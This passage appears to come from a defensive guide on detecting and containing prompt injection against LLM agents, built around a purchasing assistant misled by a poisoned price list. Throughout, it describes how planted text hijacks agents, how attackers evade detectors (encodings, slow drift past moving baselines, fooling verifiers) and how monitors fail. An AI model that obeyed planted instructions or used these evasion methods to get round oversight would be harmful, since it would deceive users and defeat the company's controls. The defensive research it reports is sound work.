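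If the measured recall is too low, the team should work out how many more false alarms it would have to review for each extra attack caught before loosening the threshold. If raising the false positive rate from 0.01 to 1 per cent increases recall from 60 to 90 per cent, the large company catches three more attacks a day and reviews 990 more false alarms, or 330 for each extra attack. That workload might be acceptable for an agent that can make payments but excessive for one that only summarises news.

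A slower second detector can make a loose threshold practical by checking only the outputs that the first one flags. Suppose the first detector flags 9 attacks and 1,000 harmless outputs. If the second keeps 90 per cent of the attacks and 2 per cent of the harmless outputs, staff receive about 8 real alarms and 20 false ones. The team should test the second detector on flagged outputs, because these are harder to classify than average and its usual error rates may not apply.

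Sometimes a detector performs badly because of how its input is formatted. Liu found that the detector Sheltron flagged 86 per cent of harmless τ-bench outputs when the software labelled their source as "other", but only 4 per cent when it labelled them as tool results. Removing the field names from AgentDojo outputs cut PIGuard's false positive rate from 20 to 7 per cent, but PIGuard still caught only 3 per cent of attacks when Liu limited false alarms to 1 per cent. Correcting the format is an easy improvement, but it won't fix a detector trained on the wrong kind of text.

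The team should repeat the procedure after any change to the detector, a tool's output format or the set of tools. Between these checks, the daily number of alarms for each tool can reveal a sudden change in false positives. Missed attacks are harder to count because a random sample of unflagged outputs will rarely include one. The practical way to track recall is to keep running new test attacks, including some designed to evade the current detector, through an isolated copy of the system.

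## Checking answers and actions for signs of a hijacked model

After the model has read its input, software can still inspect the text of the answer, the action the agent proposes, and the action's arguments, such as a recipient or an amount, before they take effect. On day 16 the purchasing assistant gives a clerk the attacker's account number without taking any action. On day 20 it drafts a payment change, which is part of its job, and only the account number is wrong.

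### Secrets, planted markers and links

The simplest check searches an answer for passwords, access keys and other secrets. It should also search the arguments of tool calls, because an agent can leak a password in an email it sends.

An attacker can evade an exact search for a secret by asking the model to write it backwards or in an encoding such as Base64. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) compared this kind of search with a probe that reads a Qwen model's activations before the model writes anything. The search scored a random attack above a random harmless case 73 per cent of the time, compared with 99.8 per cent for the probe. The researchers ran the comparison under laboratory conditions and knew where the secrets were in the prompt. An attacker can also extract a password one character per reply, so detection software has to add up the evidence over the whole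 conversation.

A planted marker is a string with no honest use, so its appearance in an answer or an outgoing message is a reason for alarm. A random string in the system prompt, for example, shows when an agent has disclosed its instructions. Chauhan and Revankar plant decoy passwords in the same format as real ones. If the model can see *m* real passwords and *k* decoys, and an attacker who can't tell them apart takes one at random, the chance of detection is

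*k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − *β*)

where *β* is the share of leaked decoys that the scan misses. With three real passwords, nine decoys and a 5 per cent miss rate, the chance is 71 per cent. It drops sharply if the prompt reveals which password opens the real database. The best arrangement is to keep real passwords in the software that runs the tools, so that the model sees only decoys.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a detector that adds decoy tools with names like "admin_shell" to the agent's list and treats any call to one as a confirmed attack, because no legitimate task needs them. A team should change the default names, since they are public and an attacker can avoid them. Decoys don't detect attacks that use only the agent's real tools.

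Links need a separate check. An answer can include an image whose web address ends with a customer's details. If the chat window loads the image automatically, it sends those details to the attacker's server. Software can refuse to load images from unlisted sites and remove links to addresses that appear in neither the user's request nor a trusted source.

### Claims that no trusted source supports

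The answer on day 16 contains no secrets, markers or links. To catch it, software has to identify the important claims, find the passage each one is based on, and check whether that source is authoritative on the question.

In *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish between whether a value is supported and whether it is authorised. A value is supported if some passage states or implies it, and authorised if the passage comes from a source that may determine it for this task. The attacker's account number is supported because it appears in the price list, but it is not authorised because a supplier's upload has no authority over the company's payment records.

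The AuthorityFlow system applies both tests, for authorisation and support, to the arguments of tool calls. In 144 cases where planted text was meant to change an argument, it cut the attack success rate from 93 to 9 per cent with a Qwen model. The rate was 62.5 per cent without the authorisation test and 28 per cent without the support test. The system reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 90 to 83 per cent. The evaluation didn't cover answers, but a team could apply the same two tests to an account number in a reply.

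A source with authority over a subject can still make false statements about it. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, count planted content as an attack when it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine. They classify a false statement about a subject within the source's authority as misinformation, which usually takes independent evidence to detect. A supplier is the normal authority on its own delivery times, so a false delivery time in its price list would pass both of AuthorityFlow's tests.

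### Tracing an action to the text that caused it

*Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) shows that an agent's reply can look normal even when the agent has completed a hidden task. Software therefore has to check actions as well as answers.

ActGuard, a system described by Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) in *ActGuard*, audits each action just before it runs. CheckTool tests every tool output for text that triggers a tool call, whereas ActGuard waits for the agent to propose an action and then looks for the text behind it:

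1. Each time the agent chooses an action, it also predicts one to three tools that it may plausibly need next.
2. At the next step, software compares the tool the agent has chosen with that prediction. An unexpected tool leads to a closer look, but the software doesn't block it, because an honest task can change direction.
3. Software splits earlier tool outputs into passages of 80 to 180 characters. If the tool was unexpected, it retrieves the five passages most relevant to the action and measures how much each one contributed to the choice. If the tool was expected, it looks for the passages that best match the action's arguments, such as an address or account number.
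4. A second model, the verifier, reads the suspect passages and their neighbours, along with the user's request, the history and the proposed action. It decides which passages contain an injected instruction.
5. Software masks those passages, and the agent chooses its action again. The audit then repeats, with at most two repairs per action. If the verifier finds nothing, the action runs.

To measure a passage's contribution in step 3, software masks the passage and recalculates how likely a model is to choose each tool. For an unexpected tool *f*, an expected tool *g* and a passage *s*, the score is

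Δ(*s*) = log [*P*(*f*) / *P*(*f* without *s*)] − log [*P*(*g*) / *P*(*g* without *s*)]

with each logarithm divided by the number of tokens in the tool's name. Suppose both names are one token long. With the passage in place, the probability of drafting a payment change is 0.6, and the probability of the expected document search is 0.1. Without it, they are 0.03 and 0.7. The score is log 20 − log (1/7), or about 4.9. Any passage that scores above zero goes to the verifier.

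A small local model can do this calculation for the main one, so ActGuard also works when the company rents its main model.

### ActGuard's results and costs

Wang, Gu and colleagues tested ActGuard on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a harder set of simulated tasks in which agents often have to follow legitimate instructions from other people. The table shows the attack success rate and the share of users' tasks that agents completed while under attack.

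| Test and agent's model | Attacks succeed, no defence | Attacks succeed, ActGuard | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, ActGuard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o mini | 51.1% | 2.1% | 35.4% | 47.5% |
| AgentDyn, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.1% | 2.3% | 7.7% | 26.1% |
| AgentDyn, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5.4% | 0% | 67.7% | 57.5% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o mini | 33.9% | 0.4% | 36.6% | 59.9% |

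The two weaker models completed more tasks with ActGuard. DeepSeek's model already resisted most of the attacks, so it had less to gain, and its task completion fell by about ten percentage points. A company with a capable model might therefore audit only actions with serious consequences.

On AgentDyn, ActGuard increased token use by about a quarter and nearly doubled the average time per task, from 54 to 106 seconds. Two systems that enforce rules or plans, CaMeL and DRIFT, took more than 200 seconds.

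Removing the search for matching arguments raised the success rate of attacks on one group of AgentDyn tasks from 3 per cent to 24.5 per cent. The choice of verifier also matters. With GPT-5 mini, about one flagged passage in eight was harmless. With GPT-4o mini, nearly one in three was harmless, and the agent completed only half as many tasks under attack as it did with GPT-5 mini.

Two attacks aimed at ActGuard didn't raise the attack success rate. In one, the researchers repeated the injected text many times to crowd out other passages. This made some tasks fail because the extra audits used up the attempts allowed. In the other, they added a request that any safety auditor pass the text. Both attacks used fixed wording, so they are a weaker test than an automated search for text that fools the verifier.

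The verifier's instructions contain a more serious weakness for the purchasing assistant. They list "To pay the bill, send payment to", followed by an account, as harmless because it supplies a payment detail. The verifier would probably confirm the hidden command in the price list as an attack, but it could pass a sentence that only gives the false account number.

Other checkers have similar gaps. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) includes the instructions for a checker that treats any recipient found in earlier tool results as not suspicious, which would include the attacker's account. In a banking test described in *PROVISO* (2026), a user asked for an extra payment to Spotify after a price rise. Planted text in a transaction named a different account, and a guard model allowed the agent to change a scheduled payment's recipient.

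### The case for fixed rules

Some researchers think detection shouldn't be the main defence. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) states the principle as "contain, do not detect", because a detector has to recognise every present and future way of hiding an attack, and lets through whatever its designers didn't anticipate. A fixed rule outside the model doesn't need to recognise the attack. Software that blocks payments to any account that isn't in the payment system stops the attacker's payment however the attacker worded the price list.

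Better models haven't removed the need for such rules. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87 per cent of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries, and 66 per cent at the largest budget tested.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection to SQL injection. Parameterised queries ended SQL injection by separating commands from data, after attempts to recognise malicious input had failed. Language models have no such fix, so the paper argues that the separation should be enforced outside the model, by a program that checks every action and that the agent can neither bypass nor alter.

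### Information-flow labels and least privilege

Narisetty and colleagues' June 2026 comparison shows that these systems mostly apply two old security ideas.

Information-flow control labels data by source and confidentiality, and uses those labels to decide which actions an agent may take. Once an agent has read untrusted text, its later decisions count as untrusted, and software blocks any sensitive action that depends on them unless a trusted source approves it.

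Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. An assistant summarising an invoice can read files but can't send email or draft payments, so an attacker who injects instructions has fewer tools to misuse.

| System | How it decides | Protects against data leaks? | Works with an existing agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Tracks where each value came from and who may read it | Yes | No, developers have to rewrite the agent |
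| FIDES | Checks trust and confidentiality labels before sensitive calls | Yes | No, developers have to adopt its planner |
| RTBAS | Checks labels, with a model making some of the judgements | Yes | Partly |
| Progent | Limits each task to certain tools and arguments | Partly | Yes |
| FORGE | Checks each action against a written policy | Partly | Yes |

CaMeL also divides the work between two models. One reads only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out which tools to call. The other reads outside text but has no tools and can only return values, such as a date or an address, to the program. Planted text therefore can't add a step to the program.

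This protection can fail when agents communicate with each other. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes an agent that includes injected text in its request to another agent. The receiving agent's planner treats the request as trusted, so it reads the injected instruction directly and can send private data to the attacker.

Labels that track only copied data also miss indirect influence, as with the poisoned search result described earlier. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that such labels can leak information for the same reason.

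### What the published tests leave open

Developers report strong results for these systems. Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1 per cent. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks under attack, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. No injection of the kind CaMeL covers succeeded.

Narisetty and colleagues warn that these figures come mostly from fixed sets of attacks written before the defence existed. Detectors and specially trained models once looked just as strong on such tests, but other researchers then adapted their attacks to twelve of those defences and succeeded against most of them more than 90 per cent of the time.

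The researchers ran a small test of their own on Progent, using a weak 7-billion-parameter model. Progent reduced attack success from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and an attack designed to trick the model that writes Progent's rules succeeded only 2.6 per cent of the time. That attack's gentler wording may have made the agent less likely to obey it, so the low figure could reflect a weak attack rather than a strong defence. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45 to 27 per cent and needed about 15 times as many model calls. The researchers' company builds security tools on this approach, so it has an interest in the result, though the researchers describe the evidence as preliminary.

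How much CaMeL disrupts ordinary work varies widely between tests. It completed 27.5 per cent of tasks in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), 13 per cent in Zhang and colleagues' tests without an attack, and none in Wang, Gu and colleagues' AgentDyn tests. AgentDyn tasks often depend on information that the agent finds while working, which a plan written in advance can't include.

Rules designed for one kind of agent may also fail on another. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and the central idea of CaMeL to agents that issue commands directly to a computer. Neither adaptation measurably improved security, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the attack success rate rose from 6.5 to 27.1 per cent under Progent. The finding applies only to those adaptations, but a team can't assume that a published result will carry over to its own agent.

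### Misleading answers and permitted actions

Rules on actions don't protect answers, even when they are perfectly enforced. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that such rules do nothing about a poisoned document that produces a misleading summary, and CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude this problem from its scope. For example, a rule that blocks unknown payees would not stop the purchasing assistant from telling the clerk the wrong account number on day 16. The clerk could then type that number into the payment system by hand.

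Rules that restrict tools also miss attacks that use a permitted tool. Zhang and colleagues at Amazon built 90 cases in which planted text tampers with the task the user requested. In one, a buyer asks for a refund of $1,074.99, although the order record allows only $899.99. The agent is supposed to issue a refund, so its choice of tool is not suspicious.

Across five models, these attacks succeeded 17 per cent of the time with no defence and 15.4 per cent with Progent. In a closer study of two of the models, Progent and DRIFT blocked at most 9.7 per cent of the tampered calls. CaMeL held the attack success rate to 1.3 per cent, but fewer tasks were completed with it, as already described.

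A filter that removes planted instructions reduced the success rate of explicit commands to 2.4 per cent, but false statements about the current situation still succeeded 12.1 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues recommend accepting each important argument only from a source with the authority to set it.

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a fixed check. Before the task starts, a model that sees only trusted input sets a rule for each sensitive argument. A payment recipient, for example, might have to come from the user's request, a named sender whose identity the email system has verified, or the user's own protected records. Ordinary software then looks for the proposed value in those sources and blocks the action if it isn't there. Rewording the planted text can't change the decision on a given value.

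On AgentDyn with GPT-4o mini, ROPE reduced attack success from 49.6 to 0.3 per cent, and attacks automatically adapted to the defence did little better. When there was no attack, ROPE reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 47 to 37 per cent. The check doesn't prove that a permitted value is the right one, so an attack could still make the agent pay the wrong supplier from the company's own list.

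The list of trusted values also needs protection. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested a check that trusted any payee it had already seen in a recipient or sender field. One planted line with the attacker's details defeated the check for 94 to 99 per cent of the transfers it would otherwise have flagged. A safer version accepts a payee only if the agent's own lookup in a trusted directory returned it.

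### A blocked action as an early signal

Fixed rules and detection also support each other, because a blocked action can reveal an attack that every earlier check missed. If software refuses the payment change on day 20 and raises an alarm, the team can follow the trace from the draft to passage 7 and then to the file. Without the alarm, the price list stays in the index, and the next clerk who asks for the account number gets the attacker's.

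OWASP recommends logging every decision to permit or deny an action, with a short reason, and suggests alerts when an agent or session has an unusually high rate of denials. Trends over many sessions can add evidence, but a single denial may be enough if it involves a payment.

Most refusals will have innocent causes. With ROPE, the agent completed about a fifth fewer tasks even when nobody was attacking it, so an alarm for every refusal would make real attacks hard to find among the false alarms. The software should prioritize cases where the blocked value conflicts with a company record and appears only in outside text.

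### The drafted payment change

The table applies these checks to the draft on day 20 and to a draft based on a price list whose only injected content is a visible sentence with the false bank details.

| Check | Price list with a hidden command | Price list with only a false sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets, markers and links | Passes | Passes |
| Decoy tools | Passes, because the assistant uses its real payment tool | Passes for the same reason |
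| ActGuard | Probably caught, if the search retrieves the command | May pass, because the verifier treats the account number as a payment detail |
| Rule on permitted tools | Passes if the assistant may always draft payment changes | Passes on the same condition |
| Rule on the account number's source | Blocked | Blocked |

If ActGuard catches the command, it masks the passage containing it and the assistant chooses again. The account number might be in a neighbouring passage that the verifier classifies as harmless, so the new draft could still contain the number. The rule on the number's source would block that draft too.

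This rule should accept bank details only from the payment system. A rule that accepted them from any verified supplier email would fail if an attacker took over the supplier's mailbox. A new account number should enter the payment system only after the company phones the supplier, as it must for a quarantined price list.

This will also block a genuine change of bank until somebody calls the supplier. If the supplier confirms the change, the clerk's approval should apply only to that exact draft. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes enforcing this with software that ties the approval to a hash of the whole tool call. If the agent then changes the account number or any other argument, the approval is no longer valid.

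The company can run the same comparison on the assistant's answers. This would have triggered an alarm on day 16, four days before the assistant drafted the payment change.

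## Finding slow changes across many sessions

False delivery times in a price list can pass every earlier check because the company has no record that contradicts them. If a supplier's competitor plants them, the assistant starts describing the supplier as slow and recommends the competitor more often. Each recommendation is plausible, and a buyer who opens the source finds the same delivery time there.

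Suppose buyers ask the assistant to recommend a supplier 100 times a day. It used to name the competitor in about 20 of its answers and now names it in about 24. Nobody could notice this change from a single answer, but a daily count can reveal it.

Small payments can add up unnoticed in the same way, for example if 200 agents each pay the same unknown seller $3 in a month. OWASP also suggests looking for approval splitting across agents, such as when several agents each request part of a payment that would need a manager's approval as a whole.

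### What to count each day

The trace already contains most of the data for these counts. The table lists five useful series, each with a harmless explanation that the team should rule out.

| Daily series | What a rise could mean | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that rely on one new document | A planted document dominates the search results | Everybody needs the new catalogue |
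| First-time recipients of emails or payments | Agents are sending data or money to an attacker | The company has new suppliers |
| Refusals followed by a completed request | Somebody is rewording an attack until it works | Users are clarifying vague requests |
| Blocked actions | Planted text keeps leading agents to propose forbidden actions | A new rule is too strict |
| Wrong answers to probe questions | Injected content has changed what the assistant tells people | The expected answers are out of date |

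Meghnagi and colleagues describe a burst of refusals followed by successful requests as a classic sign of an attack in progress. Either event is common on its own, so the software has to link them by user, session or source.

The team should divide most of these counts by the amount of activity. Otherwise, a busy week will look like an attack.

### Probe questions with known answers

A probe question is a question with a known answer that a company asks its own assistant at regular intervals. The purchasing department might ask 50 every night, including "Which bank account does this supplier use?" and "Who approves orders above $10,000?" Software takes the expected answers from the payment system and other protected records.

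These checks resemble the test questions for new documents, but they run on the whole live system, so they can reveal injected content that arrived by email or that the assistant saved to memory. In the purchasing example, a nightly question about the supplier's account could have raised an alarm within a day of the upload instead of on day 16. A single wrong account number is enough to raise the alarm, so no statistical analysis is needed.

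Some of the questions should have answers that change. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, monitored a simulated group of agents with 50 questions, 40 with constant answers and ten with changing ones. Agents that never replaced old memories were almost perfect on the constant questions but fell to about 20 per cent accuracy on the changing ones, no better than chance. A probe set with only constant answers would have missed this drop in accuracy.

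Where the company has no record to check against, as with delivery times, software can compare tonight's answer with last night's. If the answer has changed and the assistant cites a file that arrived yesterday, someone should look at the file. The probes should use the wording staff use, and the assistant should answer them without permission to act or save memories. Probes can't reveal an attack on a question nobody thought to include.

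### The cumulative-sum test

An alarm for unusually high days would miss the competitor's price list, because 24 recommendations in a day is within the normal range. The evidence is that the count stays slightly high day after day. The cumulative-sum test, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up these small differences:

1. Software subtracts the normal mean from today's count and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the count usually varies. This gives the standardised deviation, *z*.
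2. It subtracts a fixed allowance, *k*, and adds the result to a running total.
3. If the total is below zero, it resets the total to zero.
4. It raises an alarm when the total passes a limit, *h*.

As a formula, the new total is max(0, old total + *z* − *k*).

*Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides (Bourazas, 2026), explains why the allowance and the reset are needed. Without an allowance, the total would wander further from zero even if nothing had changed. The allowance pulls the total back down, so only a lasting rise can push it up. The reset discards old evidence that all was well, which could otherwise hide a later attack. The best allowance is half the shift the team wants to detect, so an allowance of 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation.

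Out of 100 recommendations, the competitor normally receives an average of 20, with a standard deviation of 4. The table uses an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5. The false price list enters the index before work starts on day 5.

| Working day | Recommendations of the competitor | *z* | Running total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 22 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 17 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | 24 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 19 | −0.25 | 0 |
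| 5 | 25 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 22 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 27 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 20 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 9 | 26 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 24 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 11 | 21 | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| 12 | 28 | 2.00 | 4.25 |
| 13 | 23 | 0.75 | 4.50 |
| 14 | 25 | 1.25 | 5.25, alarm |

The alarm comes on the tenth day of the attack, although no single day was more than two standard deviations above the mean. The change probably began just after the total was last at zero. Here that is day 5, so the team can start with the documents that arrived around then.

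Rare events need a different version of the running total, with its own limit. If agents normally email two first-time recipients a day and the team wants to detect a rise to four, the software adds each day's count minus an allowance of (4 − 2) / (ln 4 − ln 2), or about 2.9.

### False alarms, delay and affected decisions

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average time to an alarm for an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5, and compares the test with a simple daily limit of three standard deviations. The last two columns of the table apply those times to the purchasing example, assuming that buyers follow half of the extra recommendations. A shift of one standard deviation then changes two decisions a day.

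| Shift, in standard deviations | Days to alarm, daily limit | Days to alarm, cumulative sum | Decisions changed, daily limit | Decisions changed, cumulative sum |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | – | – |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 88 | 21 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 25 | 16 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 12 | 15 |

With no attack, the cumulative sum raises about one false alarm every 465 working days, or nearly two years. It detects a shift of one standard deviation after about 10 days, by which time buyers have made about 21 changed decisions. Halving the shift nearly doubles the number of changed decisions before the alarm, so a patient attacker does more damage. The daily limit detects large shifts slightly faster, so it makes sense to run both.

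The 465-day average is for a test that looks for both rises and falls. Each direction produces half of the false alarms, so a test for rises alone would average about 930 days between them.

Each additional series adds false alarms. With 20 independent series, the company would get one about every 23 days. An approximation from Bourazas suggests that a limit of about 8 would restore the average time between false alarms to 465 days. Detecting a shift of one standard deviation would then take longer, about 16 days or 33 changed decisions.

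More data shortens the delay. If buyers asked for 400 recommendations a day instead of 100, the same rise from 20 to 24 per cent would be a shift of two standard deviations, and the average delay would be four days. Pooling sessions therefore helps, as long as they are about the same kind of question. If most of the pooled sessions aren't about valves, they will hide the change.

A single conversation rarely contains enough data to reveal a slow change. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested cumulative sums and four other change detectors on 100-turn conversations in which models had to track things such as budgets and stock. Accuracy fell from about 60 to 10 per cent within 20 turns as the models' earlier replies accumulated, even without an attacker. None of the detectors gave a reliable warning across models, and one conversation had only enough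 data to reveal very large drops. Measures of logic and consistency fell much less than accuracy, so they are a poor substitute for questions with known answers.

### Model updates, seasons and new users

The test detects a change but not its cause. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists many innocent causes, including model updates, new kinds of users, different prompts and changes to the document store. OWASP recommends logging changes to models, prompts and detectors, and notes that such a change may itself be a sign of compromise. The team can mark these events on the chart, but an update on the same day as a shift may not have caused it.

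A better check is to rerun the probe questions with the old and new versions of both the model and the index. If the answers change only with the new index, the team should look for a document that caused the change. If they change only with the new model, the model update is the likely cause. This check requires a saved copy of the old index and access to the old model, which a provider may have withdrawn.

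The team can account for seasonal changes by comparing each count with the count from the same period last year or for a similar product. If recommendations of the competitor rise for valves but not for pumps, the holiday season is a poor explanation. The team can account for new users by tracking each department separately or by comparing only people who used the assistant in both periods.

Counts on neighbouring days also tend to resemble each other. A large project might raise demand for one supplier's parts for a fortnight, and the cumulative sum would treat those days as independent evidence. Bourazas gives an example in which neighbouring days are moderately correlated (0.5) and a test designed for one false alarm in 200 days raises one in 38. The usual remedy is to predict each day's count from the previous days and run the test on the prediction errors.

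### Baselines that move or were never clean

The baseline is the normal mean and standard deviation. A fixed baseline goes out of date as the business changes, but one that the software recalculates from recent days can come to include the effects of an attack.

Helm and colleagues tested both kinds of baseline on five simulated agents that learned from each other. A fixed baseline produced repeated false alarms as the agents picked up new answers. A moving baseline, calculated from the previous 200 steps, avoided most of these. They then had one agent give a planted phrase instead of its real answers, up to 75 per cent of the time. When the agent reached that level in 10 steps, the attack stood out clearly against the moving baseline. When it took 800 steps, the baseline shifted along with the attack and the measurements stayed mostly within the limits. The slow attack also left the other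 agents less accurate in the long run.

The cumulative sum has the same weakness if software keeps recalculating its mean from recent days. Once all of those days come from after the attack, the mean matches the attacker's level and the total stops growing. Helm and colleagues suspect that no monitor can accept all legitimate learning and also catch every slow attacker, but they haven't proved this.

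One practical compromise is to keep both baselines. The moving baseline helps detect sudden changes, and the team investigates whenever it drifts too far from the fixed one. The team should update the fixed baseline only after finding the reason for the drift.

Neither baseline helps if the attack began before the company started measuring. If the competitor's price list was already in the index, the company would record 24 recommendations a day as normal, and the cumulative sum would stay near zero. If a genuine price list later replaced the false one, the count would drop to 20, so a test for falls as well as rises might reveal the earlier attack. Probe questions avoid this problem when their expected answers come from protected records instead of the assistant's past behaviour.

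### Combining weak signals

A slightly suspicious passage, a first-time recipient and a changed probe answer may each be too common to investigate alone, but they deserve more attention if they trace back to the same uploaded file. Software should therefore group weak signals by document, upload link and saved note, including copies that the log connects to the original.

It is hard to judge how much evidence the signals provide together. Suppose one document in 10,000 is poisoned, and each of three detectors flags poisoned documents 20 times as often as harmless ones. If their results are independent, a poisoned document is 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 times as likely as a harmless one to get all three flags, and a document with all three has about a 44 per cent chance of being poisoned. But if all three detectors react to the same phrase, such as "update your records", the second and third flags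 add no information and the chance is only 0.2 per cent.

The same problem affects daily series. If *m* standardised series have an average correlation of *ρ*, their sum has a standard deviation of

√(*m* + *m*(*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Suppose five daily series are each 1.5 standard deviations above normal, so their sum is 7.5. If the series are independent, the sum's standard deviation is 2.2, and chance alone would produce a total this high about once in 2,500 days. If each pair has a correlation of 0.6, the standard deviation is 4.1, and a total this high would occur by chance about once a month. Such correlations are likely, because one popular new document can raise several series at once.

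The team can reduce double counting by treating repeated alarms about the same passage as one signal. If ten buyers receive the same false delivery time from one file, that shows how far the problem has spread, but it isn't ten times as much evidence that the file is malicious. A flag on the file's wording and a conflict with a company record are closer to independent, because they rely on different information. The safest method is to count how often harmless documents showed the same combination of signals in the past few months, because that count reflects any correlation between the signals.

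A shared trace also isn't enough to identify the cause. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline-booking agent that retrieves five memories before making a payment. One contains the attacker's payment address but looks routine, while a harmless one looks suspicious on several measures. Only neutralising the memory with the address prevents the agent from leaking the user's credentials.

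Running this with-and-without test on the rest of the task takes one extra replay per memory. That is too slow for live use, so Pan and colleagues use replays to train a faster model that estimates each memory's effect. A team investigating a few alarms a week could have time to run the replays instead of relying on a faster model.

### Tests of behavioural monitoring

Most published tests of behavioural monitoring examine one session at a time, and they often make detectors look better than they would be in practice. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) reviewed eleven evaluations. In the test sets that mixed attacks or other anomalies with normal behaviour, the anomalies made up 16 to 86 per cent of the samples. No evaluation varied that share, and six did not test on a second dataset.

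Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own tests. One simple detector, which used tool names and features such as the length of tool outputs, had an 88 per cent chance of scoring a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless session. But if 2 per cent of sessions were attacks, it would raise about 12 false alarms for every real one. When the researchers hid all the tool names, to imitate a company with unfamiliar tools, the detector's false positive rate rose from 19 to 66 per cent.

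Detectors trained on one collection of agent sessions did no better than chance on another. Some had learned accidental features of the data. Adding 1,200 characters to the injected text cut the simple detector's recall from 77 to 3 per cent, although the researchers didn't check whether the longer attacks would still work.

AlignmentCheck, a Meta monitor that uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request, handled the change of data much better. In the second collection, it had a 93 per cent chance of ranking a hijacked session as more suspicious than a normal one. But if 2 per cent of sessions were attacks, only about one in ten of its alarms would be real with an open model making the judgements.

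*AgentSpy* (2026) monitors the commands, files and network connections of every program an agent starts. It flagged four of five categories of attack without false alerts. Among runs that passed all their tests, 18 per cent included activity unrelated to the task. This suggests that a company needs to measure its agents' ordinary behaviour to avoid treating every oddity as an attack.

A detector that is too noisy for single sessions may still be useful when its flags are counted daily. Suppose a company runs 1,000 sessions a day and uses the simple detector from Abbasi and colleagues' tests. With no attacks, the detector flags about 192 sessions a day, with a standard deviation of 12 or 13 if sessions are independent. If 2 per cent of sessions become attacks, the count rises by roughly 0.9 standard deviations, to about 204. That is too many alarms to review individually, but a cumulative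 sum test on the daily counts would detect the rise in about 12 days.

This works only while the detector's false positive rate stays constant. If the company connects a new tool and the rate rises from 19 to 25 per cent, the detector flags about 58 more harmless sessions a day, five times the increase caused by the attack.

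## Acting on a suspicion before a breach is confirmed

Most alarms about injected content are false, and finding the real ones can take hours. An agent may need only seconds to send an email or draft a payment. The company therefore needs some responses that cause little enough disruption to use on an item that will probably turn out to be harmless.

### Seven responses, from cheapest to costliest

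| Response | What it prevents | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Log the alarm | Nothing yet, but later signals can add to it | Almost none |
| Label the item as untrusted | Sensitive actions that depend on the item | The assistant may refuse a legitimate action |
| Quarantine the item | Any further use of it | Staff go without one document |
| Hold one action for approval | That action | A short delay and a few minutes of a reviewer's time |
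| Withdraw one tool | Every action that uses the tool | Staff do that work by hand |
| Isolate the session | Anything else the session could do or save | One user loses work in progress |
| Stop the system | All further answers and actions | Everybody loses the assistant |

The order is approximate. Quarantining the only copy of a contract can cost more than holding an email.

OWASP offers a choice between no action, an automatic response and human investigation. "No action" can still include logging, which may be enough when the detector has little confidence or the possible harm is negligible. For agents, OWASP recommends containing critical incidents automatically, having a person review serious ones immediately and queuing the rest. The purchasing assistant's software could apply labels, quarantines and holds automatically, since staff can easily reverse them. A person would normally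 decide whether to withdraw a tool that a whole department uses.

Software outside the agent has to carry out the response to a suspected injection, for example by revoking the agent's credentials. Telling the agent to stop is unreliable because the injected text may include an instruction to continue. The response also has to cover the whole session, because if the software only blocks one suspicious email, a hijacked agent can try another route while staff are still reading the alarm.

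The company should decide in advance who may order the more disruptive responses. In the Coalition for Secure AI's example, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer does it, and the legal team advises. Meghnagi and colleagues count at least four owners of an AI incident: the security operations centre, the AI platform team, the application's owner and the privacy or legal office. They warn that nobody will respond if these roles are unclear.

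### When acting is worth the cost

Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *L* the loss that a response would avoid, and *C* the cost of that response if the alarm is false. The response is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

In the earlier example of a company with 100,000 tool outputs a day, 9 of 1,009 alarms were real, so *p* is about 0.9 per cent. If a real attack would cost $50,000, the left side is about $450. Holding one message costs $5, so the right side is just under $5 and the hold is justified. Shutting the system down costs $20,000, which raises the right side to about $19,800, far too high to justify a shutdown.

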